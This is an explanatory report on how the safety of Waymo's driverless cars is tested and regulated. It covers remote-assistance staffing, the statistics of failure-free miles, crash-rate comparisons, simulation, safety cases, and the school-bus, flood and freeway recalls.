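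Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, according to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the gridlock looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction matters less than it seems, because the software's rule for when a car asks for help determines how many people the company needs.

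### How many vehicles can one person help?

Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although not every car is on the road at once. About half the agents are in the Philippines. Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure, so it is unclear whether staffing has kept up with the fleet. Its recall in June covered nearly 3,900 cars, which would be about 56 per agent if the number of agents had not changed.

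Fan-out, a measure from research on people who supervise several robots, gives a rough check on such numbers. It is the time a robot can work unaided divided by the time a person spends on each request, plus one. In the queue example, this gives 25 / 0.5 + 1 = 51 cars per person. But this figure holds only if requests never overlap and the person understands each new scene immediately. If understanding the scene takes another 15 seconds, the limit falls to about 34. An operator that wants its agents to avoid mistakes like the one in Austin needs enough staff to allow for that extra time.

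A ratio of cars to agents therefore means little without the number of requests and the time each one takes. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen, but all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often people step in, and several called the figure confidential. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked NHTSA to investigate. After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University had also called for regulation of remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Without the request rates, a city can't calculate whether the companies have enough staff for its next power cut.

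## How can testing make up for reduced human oversight?

When nobody on board can correct the software, its developer needs good evidence that it rarely makes serious mistakes. The most direct way to get this evidence is to drive the vehicles and count the crashes, but fatal crashes are so rare that the distance required is enormous.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher.

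Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so that F is 0.0000000109. It would almost certainly complete its first million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance proves very little. The developer has to keep going until a fleet that dangerous would have only a 5% chance of still having a clean record. For any confidence level C, that point comes when

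(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing it by F gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

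These distances only show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that.

The calculation also assumes that F stays the same, but a software update can change it. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), an increase of about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the company would need about 70 weeks to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged version of its software.

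Miles driven with older versions still provide some evidence about the safety of a new one, because most of the software stays the same from one release to the next. How much weight to give them is a matter of judgement, since a change in one module can cause a failure in a situation that the old version handled well.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows its results to June 2026.

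| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for the large effect of chance on such a small number, the reduction would be at least about 85%. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant.

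The company counts all the crashes it reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage data for the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For the human rate, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

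Some of Waymo's choices favour Waymo. For example, it raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes that go unreported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in the last row would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction.

Outsiders can check much of this because Waymo publishes the data and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes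 in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road.

The results cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's advantage is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where it had 88 with an injury against 169 expected. These injury crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total, and the published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was hit from behind.

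Human drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. To account for the old cars, a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because the available mileage data do not show which drivers were.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that a CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents. The low crash rate and the incidents can both be real, because running a red light without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

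### Scenario libraries and automated searches

In a simulator, developers can produce rare events whenever they want. They collect traffic situations from crash reports, recorded drives and engineers' ideas in a scenario library, and run each new software version through all of them. The unlit car stopped in the lane could be one entry, with variations in its angle, its distance, the road surface and other features. Six such features with ten values each make a million combinations. At 30 seconds a run, one simulator working in real time would need almost a year to test them all, so developers use many computers or test only a sample.

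Waymo tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting the software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is good evidence that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now. But every crash in that set began with a human error, so the test could not reveal mistakes that only software makes. An engineer also has to think of a situation, or find it in a recording, before adding it to a library.

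An automated search can find failures that nobody thought of. A program runs a scenario, changes it slightly, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeats this until the car crashes. The search does not show how often these failures would happen on the road. It may also produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when the car is stationary and another car hits its side.

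The score also affects which failures a search finds. If the program searches for near-collisions, it will not flag a car that drives past a stopped school bus when no child is nearby.

Simulator results are only as reliable as the simulator is realistic. A simulated camera image may lack the glare and spray of a wet night, so the perception software detects a stopped car earlier than it would on a real road. Simulated pedestrians may also behave more predictably than real ones. Developers can check some results by staging the same scenarios on a test track, but they cannot send a real child running in front of a car. Flaky tests add to the uncertainty because a pass may be partly luck.

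Every test also needs a rule for passing. "No collision" is easy to check, but many rules depend on circumstances. For example, a car should drive through a shallow puddle but stop for deep water. Someone has to decide how deep is too deep, and the car may not be able to measure the depth. If the specification has the wrong rule, the software can pass every test and still be unsafe. ISO 21448 covers this hazard, among others.

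### Planted faults and surprised drivers

Ordinary driving rarely tests a car's backups, but engineers can test them by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose. They might disconnect the lidar, delay a message by 150 milliseconds or delete a stopped car from the perception module's output, then check whether the test vehicle still stops safely. For a driverless service, they could also send the vehicle a wrong answer from remote assistance, like the one in Austin, and check whether anything prevents it from acting on that answer.

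Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and combinations quickly become too many to test. Fifty single faults form 1,225 pairs. A broken sensor is also easier to simulate than a weakness in a neural network. Engineers would think to simulate a network that misses unlit cars at a certain angle only if they already suspected that weakness.

With partial automation, the driver is one of the backups, so researchers have to test the driver and the car together. In an unannounced-failure trial, a volunteer supervises the system on a test track or in a simulator. Without warning, the car drifts out of its lane or fails to brake for an obstacle, and the researchers record whether the volunteer intervenes in time.

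Researchers can surprise each volunteer properly only once, so these trials tend to be small. The reasoning behind the 275 million miles applies here too. If all 30 drivers in a trial intervene, the researchers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten drivers would fail to intervene.

The result may also be too optimistic, because volunteers who first used the system an hour earlier have not had weeks of uneventful trips to build trust in it. Some of the Boston volunteers became much more distracted only in their second fortnight.

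### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries and said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Based on its own model, the company said a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

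If both cars are travelling at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared, a human driver who starts braking only 0.3 seconds later than the software will hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6. The model's result is therefore plausible, but very sensitive to the reaction time assumed for the human.

Waymo's research uses a reference driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and looking in the right direction. This driver is harder to beat than the average driver. But if the comparison puts the reference driver in the same situation and at the same speed as the automated vehicle, it leaves out anything a careful person might have done before the child appeared.

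Regulators are asking about that earlier period. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings and how the software is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits. It is also examining what the car did after the impact.

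A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. If the attentive human starts braking one second after the child appears, and slows from 17 mph to 14 mph before hitting the child, the driver must have been about 8.9 metres away when the child came into view. A driver with the same reaction time who had already slowed to 12 mph because of the school and the parked cars would have stopped after 7.4 metres, before reaching the child.

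The reaction time and braking force are assumptions, so this does not show that a human would have avoided the collision. Many drivers would not have slowed to 12 mph. But even if Waymo's model is accurate about how well its car braked, NHTSA could still find that the car was going too fast for the street.

### Safety cases and approval

Since no single test is enough, developers can combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an automated vehicle should address. The developer has to support its claims with reasoning and evidence, and an independent assessor checks the result. The standard does not set a required number of test miles or a pass mark.

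One claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm. This depends on smaller claims that each need their own evidence, for example that the perception software recognises the flashing lights, that no other driving rule overrides the stop, and that remote assistants answer questions about buses correctly. UL 4600 also expects the developer to keep checking the claims after launch, so the developer should reopen this part of the safety case if even one car drives past a stopped school bus.

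The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it. If the developer overlooks a hazard, the argument can still look complete, and the assessor has to notice what is missing.

Waymo says it relies on its safety case and internal approval criteria, not on its crash statistics, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It offers the crash data for download, but not the test results behind those decisions. Outsiders can therefore check the cars' past performance more easily than Waymo's reasons for expecting a new version to be safe.

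Countries that apply the UN rules require approval before a vehicle goes on sale. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on the road. The system has to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. In January 2026, a UN working group agreed on a draft regulation for ADS in general, which would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring after launch.

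In the United States, NHTSA does not approve new vehicle technology in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but do not include a driving test for an ADS. NHTSA can investigate once a problem appears.

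States can control where driverless cars operate. California requires permits, and rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let its DMV restrict part of a company's service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Under this system, US regulators often don't find out whether a software fix works until thousands of cars are using it.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

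Waymo explains the fault behind its school-bus recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

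Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. After what it calls successful validation, the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. The filing reports no collisions and does not describe the validation tests.

This fault explains only some of the incidents. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the last on 14 November. But the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's public schools had reported six since May. Any pass before the August release must have had another cause.

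Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's count of these passes had reached 20 by 1 December, and according to Education Week (2026) it was 23 by late January. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented the pass on 12 January, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. Waymo may therefore have removed the fault it found without stopping its cars from passing buses.

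Waymo's chief safety officer said that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This may be true, but it is a low standard, since five ordinary cars also passed the bus on 12 January, according to the NTSB. The law requires every driver to stop, even if others do not. The Austin district had asked Waymo to suspend service at bus times until it could guarantee that its cars would stop, and says that the company refused.

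On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The school districts' published counts do not show this, so NHTSA probably knows of other cases or is counting a narrower type of incident.

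Waymo told Reuters that it has received no citations since March 2026. Austin's count rose by about four between late November and late January, or roughly one every two school weeks. If that rate had continued, the chance of six school weeks without an increase would have been only 5%, according to the formula for failure-free miles. The period from March to November contains more than six school weeks even without the summer holidays, so the improvement is probably real.

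This assumes that the cars met school buses as often as before and that cameras and police still caught violations. It is also evidence for whatever had changed by March, not for the November update, which was not enough on its own if cars were still passing buses in January.

### Keeping cars away from the problem

Waymo first dealt with flooded roads by restricting where and when its cars drove. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

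That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. These interim restrictions narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars stop for deep water, so they could work only if Waymo knew about the flooding before a car got there.

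A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

A journalist riding in another Waymo car that day got stuck three times. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the car entered one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from something like a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

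Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. A pause protects people while it lasts, but it provides no evidence about how the cars handle floods. To show that a final remedy works, Waymo would have to test cars on roads with different depths of water. It would have to count both how often they drive into deep water and how often they stop for puddles, because a car that stopped for every puddle would avoid deep water but block traffic when it rained.

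A similar problem has returned on freeways. After seven cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May, Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its cars began returning to freeways on 29 July after a software update, according to Freedom Bunker. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco the next day. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a further recall with no final fix, but no published NHTSA document yet confirms this account.

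California's freeway ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV evidence that its corrections work, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. According to CBS News, Waymo has also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states and is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Those specialists have the same job as the safety driver in Tempe, so Waymo also has to make sure they keep watching the road.
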